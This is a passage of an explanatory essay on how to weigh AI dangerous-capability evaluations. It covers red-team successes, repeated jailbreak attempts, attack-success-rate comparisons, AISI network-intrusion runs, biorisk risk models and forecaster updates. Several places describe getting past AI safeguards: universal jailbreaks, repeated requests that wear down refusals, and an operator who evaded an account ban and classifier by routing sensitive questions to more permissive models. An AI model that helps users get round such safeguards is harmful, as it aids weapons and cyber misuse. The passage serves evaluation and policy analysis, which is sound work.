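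Kaur calculates that a clean run and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. The harmful output is stronger evidence at lower rates, and the clean run is stronger at higher ones. At about 1 in 375, one harmful output is no evidence either way, and at rates above that it favours the safer hypothesis. These thresholds depend on the number of prompts, and with 100,000 the two results are equally strong at about 1 in 144,000.

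Testers who report a failure also need to report how many trials they ran. If the elevated rate is 1 harmful output in 100 trials, seeing one in five trials raises the probability that the rate is elevated from 50% to 66%, while seeing one in 520 trials lowers it from 50% to 13%.

One harmful output can at most double the odds in this comparison, however rare the harm, because the alternative is a rate half as high. But if the alternative is that the model can never produce the output, one genuine example rules it out. Kaur warns against confusing these two questions. With an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, the harmful output provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean run on a logarithmic scale. Someone who instead compared the clean run with the evidence that the model can produce the output at all would get a factor of about 18.

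### Successes that any model would give

A real, reproducible red-team success can still tell us nothing about whether a model is dangerous. Kaur shows that if a campaign works on 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, neither its success nor its failure helps distinguish between them.

A single success still proves that the model can produce the output. But if acceptable models can produce it too, the output doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one. Testers can roughly check this by running the same campaign on an older model that people have used for some time without the harm appearing.

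Easy tests of capability have the same weakness. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 94%. If a new model succeeds once on a typical task of this kind, the likelihood ratio is just 1.06 in favor of it being as capable as GPT-6 Astra rather than only as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

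**1 − (1 − p)^k**

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. If these are the true rates, the newer version raises an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 30% to 60% with one attempt, and from 83% to 99% with five independent attempts. The improvement therefore matters much more to an attacker who gets one attempt than to one who can keep trying.

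Ten attempts aren't enough to estimate the rate precisely, though. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of succeeding within five attempts could be as low as 29% or as high as 99.5%. The data also don't clearly show that the newer version is better. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time.

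Real attempts are often not independent. A defender who notices a failed break-in may fix the flaw or block the attacker, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. The chance of success can also rise between attempts if the attacker learns from each failure. Attempts may also all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that can't recognise the only flaw in a particular network will probably still fail if it is run a hundred times.

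An average refusal rate over many different requests doesn't show whether repeating a request would eventually get an answer. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same chance of being answered each time someone tried it, an attacker would need 26 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting an answer from Astra, but only five with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra instead always answered 8.5% of the requests and never answered the rest, repeating a request would make no difference. The published average is consistent with either case, and it doesn't show how useful the answers were.

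Chouldechova and colleagues asked two of Meta's Llama 2 models 100 harmful questions, many times each, under 49 settings. Under most settings, a single attempt got a harmful answer about 20% of the time on average. But the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts varied a good deal between settings, because some settings gave many more questions a small chance of success.

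Counting attempts also leaves out how much work each one takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how long each tester spends getting round the safeguards and how many harmful requests the tester fulfils in that time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), so a vague answer doesn't count as a full success. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the evaluators add the time it would take to get a new account.

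The developer then estimates how many people would put in that much work. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack if it took 100 hours, but only 40 would if it took 300. Safeguards that add 200 hours would prevent 60 attempts, even if the testers eventually got past them every time. Clymer and colleagues also want the testers to be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, so that the estimate is conservative.

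This calculation can fail if somebody finds a universal jailbreak, an easily repeated method that gets the model to comply with every request. Anyone who copies the method avoids the 200 hours of work, so a single success can raise the success rate for everybody else. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, with developers fixing weaknesses before the estimated risk passes an agreed limit.

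### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Many studies report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which testers got a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates often can't show that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method works better. Two rates are comparable only if they both accurately measure the same thing.

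Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded 89% of the time on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But their method produced 392 answers to each request and selected the one that a scoring program rated most harmful, while the older method produced a single final answer. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

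They also tried 160 of Chu and colleagues' plain requests on a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with no special method. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods Chu and colleagues tested scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they give little reason to think that most of the methods work better than simply repeating a plain request.

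Grading errors can create a difference between models that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

**share of harmful answers caught × α + share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − α)**

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Errors like these can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a grader based on ChatGPT.

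Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their criticism to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour, and their argument allows for careful comparisons. OpenAI's figures for its two models come from its own set of tests, which makes a mismatch in counting less likely, but the comparison still depends on graders judging both models' answers equally well.

### What the Zero Energy runs add

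AISI's Zero Energy results, published in December 2026, provide both kinds of evidence. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover and carry out an attack on their own in a company network whose design security experts had reviewed. One confirmed break-in would have shown that they could, at least under the conditions of the test. A false finding is unlikely here, since checking whether a model has taken over a simulated network is usually much easier than checking whether its biological advice would work. The models also had to find their own route, because AISI hadn't planted one.

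GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs also put a rough lower limit on its success rate. If its true rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving out unfinished runs could be misleading if models tended to get stuck in them, but leaving out this one makes little difference, because counting it as a failure would still give a lower limit of 66%.

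These limits apply only to Zero Energy. Twelve runs on one network can't show what share of real companies the model could break into. The network's difficulty gives some reason to expect the model to succeed on easier ones. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold out for much longer.

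GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the successes more informative because they show that the test separates models that Irregular's easier network tasks barely distinguished. The failures are also evidence that the network wasn't so weak that any capable model could compromise it.

Cost affects how often attacks might happen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and its fastest about $50, while Constantin gives a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so these are also roughly the costs per success. For about $10,000, an attacker could pay for 60 runs at the $168 median. If real defences cut the success rate to 5% and the attacker tried 60 different companies, the expected number of break-ins would be three, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. The 5% is invented, and the attempts wouldn't be fully independent if the companies used the same defences or warned each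 other. But at this price, even a low success rate could make the attacks worthwhile for a criminal.

The absence of defenders weakens the evidence about real attacks more than the evidence about technical skill. A security team might have noticed the intruder during a run, which typically lasted 15 hours. Irregular's results suggest that detection could matter. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored almost the same on Irregular's evasion tasks (52% versus 51%). Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

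The setup error that gave the models extra access at the start is harder to weigh. It may only have saved them time getting access they could have obtained themselves. But if they couldn't have, the testers supplied an essential step, and the runs show what the models can do after someone else has got them partway in. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures would show that the access wasn't enough by itself. The best fix is to correct the error and run the test again. Until then, an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the access was essential should be at most 80% sure, from this test alone, that the models could have broken in without it.

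These details also affect what the result shows about OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in two ways. One is to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, and a few successes on a realistic network are good evidence that a model can do this. The other is to exploit unknown flaws in many real-world systems. Testing for this requires many systems, no matter how often the model succeeds on one.

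AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not achieve the same success rates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly says that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. But *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. These claims are compatible because a customer has to get past OpenAI's safeguards, but companies also have to prepare for stolen models and for downloadable ones, which are only months behind.

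## How far do risk models and forecasters move when results come in?

The examples so far have used invented figures, such as a 2% chance of harm from a capable model. Some researchers make reasoned estimates instead by putting a number on each step leading to harm and combining the numbers. Others ask experts and experienced forecasters for the overall probability of harm, then ask how a particular test result would change it.

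### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out state weapons programmes, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

The table gives Righetti's central estimates. Where a cell has three figures, they are for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money to try.

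| Parameter | Without AI help | With AI help | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | None |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Trial result for graduates, judgement for the others |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | Judgement that two effects cancel |
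| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Judgement |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Same | None |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | None |

The number of people is among the better-supported figures because it comes from data on degrees and wealth. The share able to do the laboratory work is much less certain and depends on persistence. In a survey that Righetti used, the median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making influenza after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. But Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would continue for three, and only 8% would continue for a year. To add many new attackers, an AI model would therefore have to help novices succeed within three to six months, so a trial lasting a few months is more relevant than it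 may seem.

The third parameter covers obtaining DNA, setting up a working laboratory, escaping detection and releasing the virus. One of Righetti's comparisons is a database in which 21 of 82 individuals (26%) who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons obtained one.

There is very little evidence on how many people would try. Past cases of people who might have turned to an epidemic virus suggest about 0.01 per million graduates a year, while publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest 0.1. Righetti's estimate for graduates is between the two, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most attempts. For the poison ricin, they show about one case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that there were actually more than ten a year.

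Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three probabilities: a 40% chance that a known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, or roughly 20%. The death estimate is based on past epidemics and is sensitive to the worst ones. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average in most of Righetti's sources from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

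### What the sevenfold rise depends on

Righetti then supposes that two evaluations come back positive. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In a planning exercise, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

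These results are medians from Righetti's simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each parameter from its range and multiplies the values. Multiplying the middle values in the table doesn't reliably give the same answer, and neither does adding medians. The median yearly chance of an attack is 0.35% for the biologists, 0.1% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is 1%, because the simulation occasionally draws very high values for one group or another.

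The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks people without one are much less likely to try.

In the table, only the rise in the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% comes directly from an evaluation. Righetti chose the other increases by judgement. The biologists' success rate doubles because a model that helps graduates would probably help experts too, and the graduates' willingness doubles because an easier attack would tempt more people. The planning exercise changes no number because Righetti assumes that better plans would raise success about as much as the lower average ability of the new attackers would reduce it.

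Expected deaths depend heavily on people's willingness to try, which testing a model can't measure. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, about 33 times Righetti's central estimate, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

A different evaluation would affect the last two parameters. If experts using AI designed a virus that a panel thought comparable to COVID-19, Righetti would raise the estimated chance of an epidemic to 30% and the estimated death toll to 10 million. The yearly probability would then rise only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

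Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

A developer whose model reached these thresholds shouldn't automatically multiply its risk estimate by seven. The 0.15% is the risk if models give no such help, so it is the right starting point only for someone who was already sure that they don't. An evaluator who thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the capability should have started at 0.33%, and a perfectly reliable positive result would roughly triple that, to 1.05%. For an evaluator who thought the chance was 50%, the same result would raise the estimate from 0.6% to 1.05%, and an equally reliable negative result would lower it to 0.15%.

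The closest real test so far is the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The upper bound of its 95% interval was a gain of about 7 percentage points on tasks that stood in for making a virus, so models from summer 2025 had probably not reached Righetti's 10-point threshold.

### What experts said a result would mean

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then said how various test results would change that estimate.

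The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent didn't expect models to match that team until after 2030. When the researchers checked with SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

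The experts' median estimate was 1.25% for a world in which AI let half of non-experts make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

In April 2026, the same institute published *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues measured how forecasters responded to a real result. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial came out. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing that the models had made no significant difference. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

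The forecasters also learned one another's predictions before answering again, so the trial may not account for all nine increases.

Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median risk would be 0.7%, roughly double the original. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

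### Do the numbers fit together?

Dividing the odds after a result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that the forecasters implicitly used.

| Source | Result | Risk before | Risk after | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Models match the best virologists on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
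| Parry and colleagues | 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Parry and colleagues | 50% succeed with AI | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.4 |
| Parry and colleagues | Actual trial: 5% with AI, 7% without | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the first row is coherent for someone who thought the result unlikely. Under the 1/P(C) limit, the estimate can rise fivefold only if the prior probability of the result was 20% or less. People who didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030 probably gave a much lower probability for early 2026, the test date the survey specified. If they gave 10%, the risk without the capability would be about 0.17%, and the weighted average of the two cases would be the original 0.3%.

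The order of the first two rows is harder to defend. Enabling half of non-experts to make influenza is a much bigger step towards an epidemic than doing well on a written test, yet the experts considered it slightly less alarming. They probably judged each scenario separately and gave similar answers to anything that sounded serious. It is less likely that they took the test score as a sign of fast progress in general, because the laboratory result would be one too.

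The 2026 answers about imaginary trials fit a simple model in which the risk from novices grows in proportion to the share who succeed. Suppose that novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% risk, and accidents, states and experts account for the other 0.2. Raising the share of novices who succeed from 5% to 25% then gives 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, which matches the median. Raising it to 50% gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. It is therefore reasonable to expect a fivefold uplift to only about double the risk if novices account for a small part of it to begin with. The 30 people who kept their estimates after the actual trial were also reasonable if they thought AI-assisted novices added almost nothing to the risk, or if they had expected the result.

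The forecasters' predictions of the trial don't fit the same pattern. They expected a 27% success rate with AI, which would imply a risk of about 0.7%, but their starting estimate was 0.3%. If they thought the trial was equally likely to put the risk at 0.7% or 0.2%, they should have started at 0.45%. Starting at 0.3% would mean giving the worse result only a 20% chance. A forecaster who really expected 27% should therefore have started with a higher estimate and lowered it by more than a third after the trial.

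The median estimate among the people who predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, proportionally more than everyone else's. Their estimates should have changed least, since the trial surprised them least. But this group had only 15 members, and eight of them didn't change their estimates.

These checks are limited because the averaging rule applies to each person's probabilities and to the group's mean, but not to medians, which can come from different people for different questions. The imaginary trials also used newer models than the real one. The answers moved in sensible directions, and none moved impossibly far, but they don't look as if they came from one consistent set of beliefs.

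### Why did the estimate stay at 0.3%?

By April 2025 a model had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues first surveyed their forecasters, after hearing about the trial in August 2025, the median was 0.3% again.

The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions. The later one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should raise its estimate, if anything. Chance differences in who answered are also unlikely to explain the gap. The middle half of the later answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, which with 77 people gives a rough 95% interval for the median of 0.05% to 0.5%. Including more superforecasters doesn't explain the gap either, because the earlier panel's superforecasters had agreed with its experts.

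Safeguards could explain part of the gap. In the 2025 survey, jailbreak protection and compulsory DNA screening together cut the estimated odds of an epidemic by about two-thirds. Applying the same cut to 1.5% gives about 0.5%. But that cut assumes compulsory screening, and Righetti noted in 2025 that governments' screening guidelines weren't legally binding.

Some of the later forecasters may not have known about o3's score. Others may have known and decided that the test meant less than they had thought. People who imagine a model matching top virologists probably also imagine it coaching novices through laboratory work. If a model then gets the score without clear signs that it can coach novices, it is reasonable to lower the estimate again. The danger is that forecasters can dismiss every result this way once a model achieves it, so that no test ever raises their estimates.

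We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, because nobody asked the first panel again after telling them about o3. But the written-test answer looks unreliable. The two panels gave nearly the same risk, 1.25% and 1.3%, when they imagined half of novices succeeding at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues later found that models of o3's generation gave novices little visible help with that work. These findings are a reason to be wary of using the 1.5% as the risk implied by a high score on a virology exam. The 0.3% isn't well supported either, because the forecasters disagreed widely.

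### Converting a hacking score into a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert benchmark results into risk estimates more directly. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks an employee of a large American company, installs malicious software and steals data or money. They studied one step, creating and deploying the software, and started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI.

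Security experts looked at five of the Cybench hacking exercises, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the AI model could reliably solve. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

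These figures imply likelihood ratios of about 1.3 to 1.6 for the models of the time and 2 to 5.6 for the stronger one. If nothing else in the attack changed, the stronger model would make a complete attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

Most of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a model that could solve the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55% to 60%, and both people who answered in the other group said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that had it would help them a lot. The second replied that real attacks are much messier than the exercises, and that few people know how to use a model well in an attack. Better scores on the same exercises wouldn't settle this disagreement.

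Murray and colleagues had usable answers from only five people, who spent two hours on the exercise. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks kept getting harder. The estimates are therefore rough, but the disagreement they exposed is useful because other evidence can address it. For example, AISI's Zero Energy runs required models to carry out a whole attack on a realistic network, which partly addresses the complaint about tidy puzzles.

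Concentrating on one step also misses some of what AI changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. It treats a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to hit richer or better-defended victims as separate effects. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 25% to 35% and let it attack three times as many companies, successful attacks would rise 4.2-fold, but a conversion like the one from Cybench would show only the 1.4-fold increase from the higher chance of success.

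*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure. Experts estimate each factor at different benchmark scores, and a simulation combines their estimates, including their uncertainty. The procedure shows where a test result enters the calculation, but experts still have to decide how much a given score changes each factor.

### Bottlenecks and precaution

Some researchers think capability results should move risk estimates only a little, because obstacles other than capability matter more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

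A strong bottleneck means harm is almost as unlikely with the capability as without it, so the likelihood ratio for harm is close to 1. The biological evidence gives this view some support. AI models greatly improved novices' answers at a computer but helped them little in the laboratory, and in Righetti's risk model, better laboratory skills alone have a limited effect.

The argument is weaker when AI eases several bottlenecks at once. Righetti's largest estimates come from combining greater skill with greater willingness, and a model that troubleshoots experiments may also help with planning. Slow organisational change is less of an obstacle for criminals than for hospitals or banks, because a criminal working alone doesn't need anyone's approval to adopt a new tool. It is also relatively easy to check whether a software attack works, and AI is strongest at tasks that are easy to check.

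Others treat positive results as a reason for precaution even when the probability of harm remains low or unknown. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against weapons-related use because the model's test results were improving, and called this a "precautionary decision". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives similar reasons for the stronger biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The company had been confident that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could no longer say this about the newer ones.

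This position is compatible with small updates, because a decision depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. If there is only a 10% chance that models have reached the thresholds, the expected loss is about $10 billion a year, and safeguards that halved it would be worth up to $5 billion a year. A precaution still has to be worth its expense and the research it blocks by mistake. It is worth less if only one developer takes it, since attackers can use another developer's model.

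### What incidents add

Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations can't show whether anyone would use a capability to develop biological weapons. Its September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used its models for research that could support weapons development. These cases provide evidence about access and safeguards, which capability tests don't measure.

In one case, a platform hid the locations of dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and later set up the platform to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. A risk model that treats a regional ban or a refusal as the end of an attempt is therefore too optimistic.

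The classifiers limited the help some users got. A researcher planning work on bird flu could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help. But Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead with little interference, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

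The cases are much weaker evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent attack with Claude's help. Many of the projects had links to states or official research programmes, so they fall outside Righetti's model of lone attackers. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It chose the published cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such behaviour is.

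Confirmed attempts by lone attackers would be much more informative. Righetti's central estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million a year, amounts to about 0.6 attempts a year among 20 million people. At that rate, the chance of three or more attempts in one year would be about 2%. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would be 94%, so confirming three or more would multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 40. Finding none is weaker evidence. If investigators detect one attempt in five, a year without a detection would divide those odds by only about three.

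Cybercrime incidents already bear on the disagreement that Murray and colleagues found. Anthropic describes individuals and small groups attacking many victims in operations that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Free software for organising such agents now reproduces much of the set-up that the sceptical experts thought few people could manage. Some of the criminals were already experienced, and Anthropic had no comparison group working without AI, so the cases don't measure how much the models added. But they count against the view that hacking ability shown in tests is of little use in real attacks, especially as none of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models.

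## What is lost when a score is reported only as above or below a threshold?

In Righetti's risk model, AI raises graduates' laboratory success by 10 percentage points. If a developer reported only whether its AI had produced at least that gain, readers could not tell a gain of 9 points from no gain, or a gain of 11 points from one of 40.

Suppose scores on an evaluation average 70 for models with a dangerous capability and 50 for models without it, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If the developer sets the threshold at 60, 84% of capable models and 16% of the others score above it. "Above the threshold" then has a likelihood ratio of 5.3, and "below the threshold" has a ratio of 0.19.

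The likelihood ratio of an exact score x is the height of the first curve at x divided by the height of the second, which simplifies to:

**likelihood ratio = e^((x − 60) ÷ 5)**

The table starts from a 50% chance that the model has the capability.

| Score | Likelihood ratio of the exact score | Chance of capability, given the score | Chance of capability, given only the label |
|---|---|---|---|
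| 40 | 0.02 | 2% | 16% |
| 59 | 0.82 | 45% | 16% |
| 61 | 1.2 | 55% | 84% |
| 70 | 7.4 | 88% | 84% |
| 80 | 55 | 98% | 84% |

Scores of 59 and 61 are almost the same evidence, but if they are reported only as below and above the threshold, the risk estimate is 16% for the first and 84% for the second. About a quarter of the models in each group score within five points of the threshold, where even the exact score is weak evidence.

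On average, the loss is smaller than these cases suggest. If the model is capable, an evaluator who sees the exact score will on average assign a 78% probability to its being capable, compared with 73% for one who sees only the label.

Once a model's score is known, labelling it "above" or "below" the threshold adds no information about whether the model is capable, because the score and the threshold determine the label. The label's likelihood ratio is therefore 1. When only the label is reported, "above" has a likelihood ratio of 5.3, which is the average of the ratios for all scores above 60, weighted by how often incapable models get each one. The threshold may show where experts think danger begins, but a developer can publish it alongside the score.

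### Near misses, trends and partial progress

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report released with the models, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans scored 25% on average with only the internet, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

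Both models were below the lower threshold, but Anthropic treated them differently because Opus 4 was "sufficiently close" that the company couldn't rule out the dangerous capability. The uncertainty in the scores supports that decision. The card reports 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group and 25% ± 13% for the internet group. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, and the upper end is well above the threshold.

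No model could have reached the upper line, an uplift of 5, in this trial. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. A result below the upper line was therefore no evidence of how capable a model was.

Reporting only the label also hides trends. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had an uplift of 1.53 on the same scoring, so the sequence was 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53, with the same label each time. Reporting only that a model is "comparable to the last one" can also hide a series of small gains, a problem Anthropic calls frog-boiling. On a test of creative biology, Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41% and Opus 4 averaged 45%, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large improvement. Five gains of that size would total 20 points, the full gap between incapable and capable models in the example above.

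Reporting only that a score is above a threshold hides the differences between models that exceed it. Anthropic set its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at the average expert score of 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 was already above it, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% a year later, so both would be reported the same way.

The most information can be lost when only full success counts. In another test in the card, models had to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past suppliers' screening. Every model met one requirement, but none met both. A report of "no successes" would not have distinguished them from a model that met neither.

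Suppose a task has six independent steps, and a model attempts all six in each of ten runs. A weak model gets each step right 50% of the time and a strong one 70%. The weak model has an 85% chance of finishing the ten runs without a full success, and the strong one has a 29% chance, so that result is about 3 times as likely with the weak model. But if the tested model got 42 of the 60 steps right, that count is about 140 times as likely with the strong model. This is why the intermediate steps in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were worth reporting, and why "no full successes" can mislead much as toxicologists' "no observed effect" can.

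A verdict can even leave out a study's most interesting finding. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The evidence is weak because the group was so small and the tasks were fairly basic, but it suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many specialists think. A reader who saw only "no uplift" might have concluded the opposite.

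### How developers turn scores into decisions

Anthropic uses rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, and rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed the threshold. A low score is enough to rule out the capability. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, and most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations. A model can therefore score too high to rule out the capability long before anyone has completed a rule-in evaluation.

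Some tests have two thresholds. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out, above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

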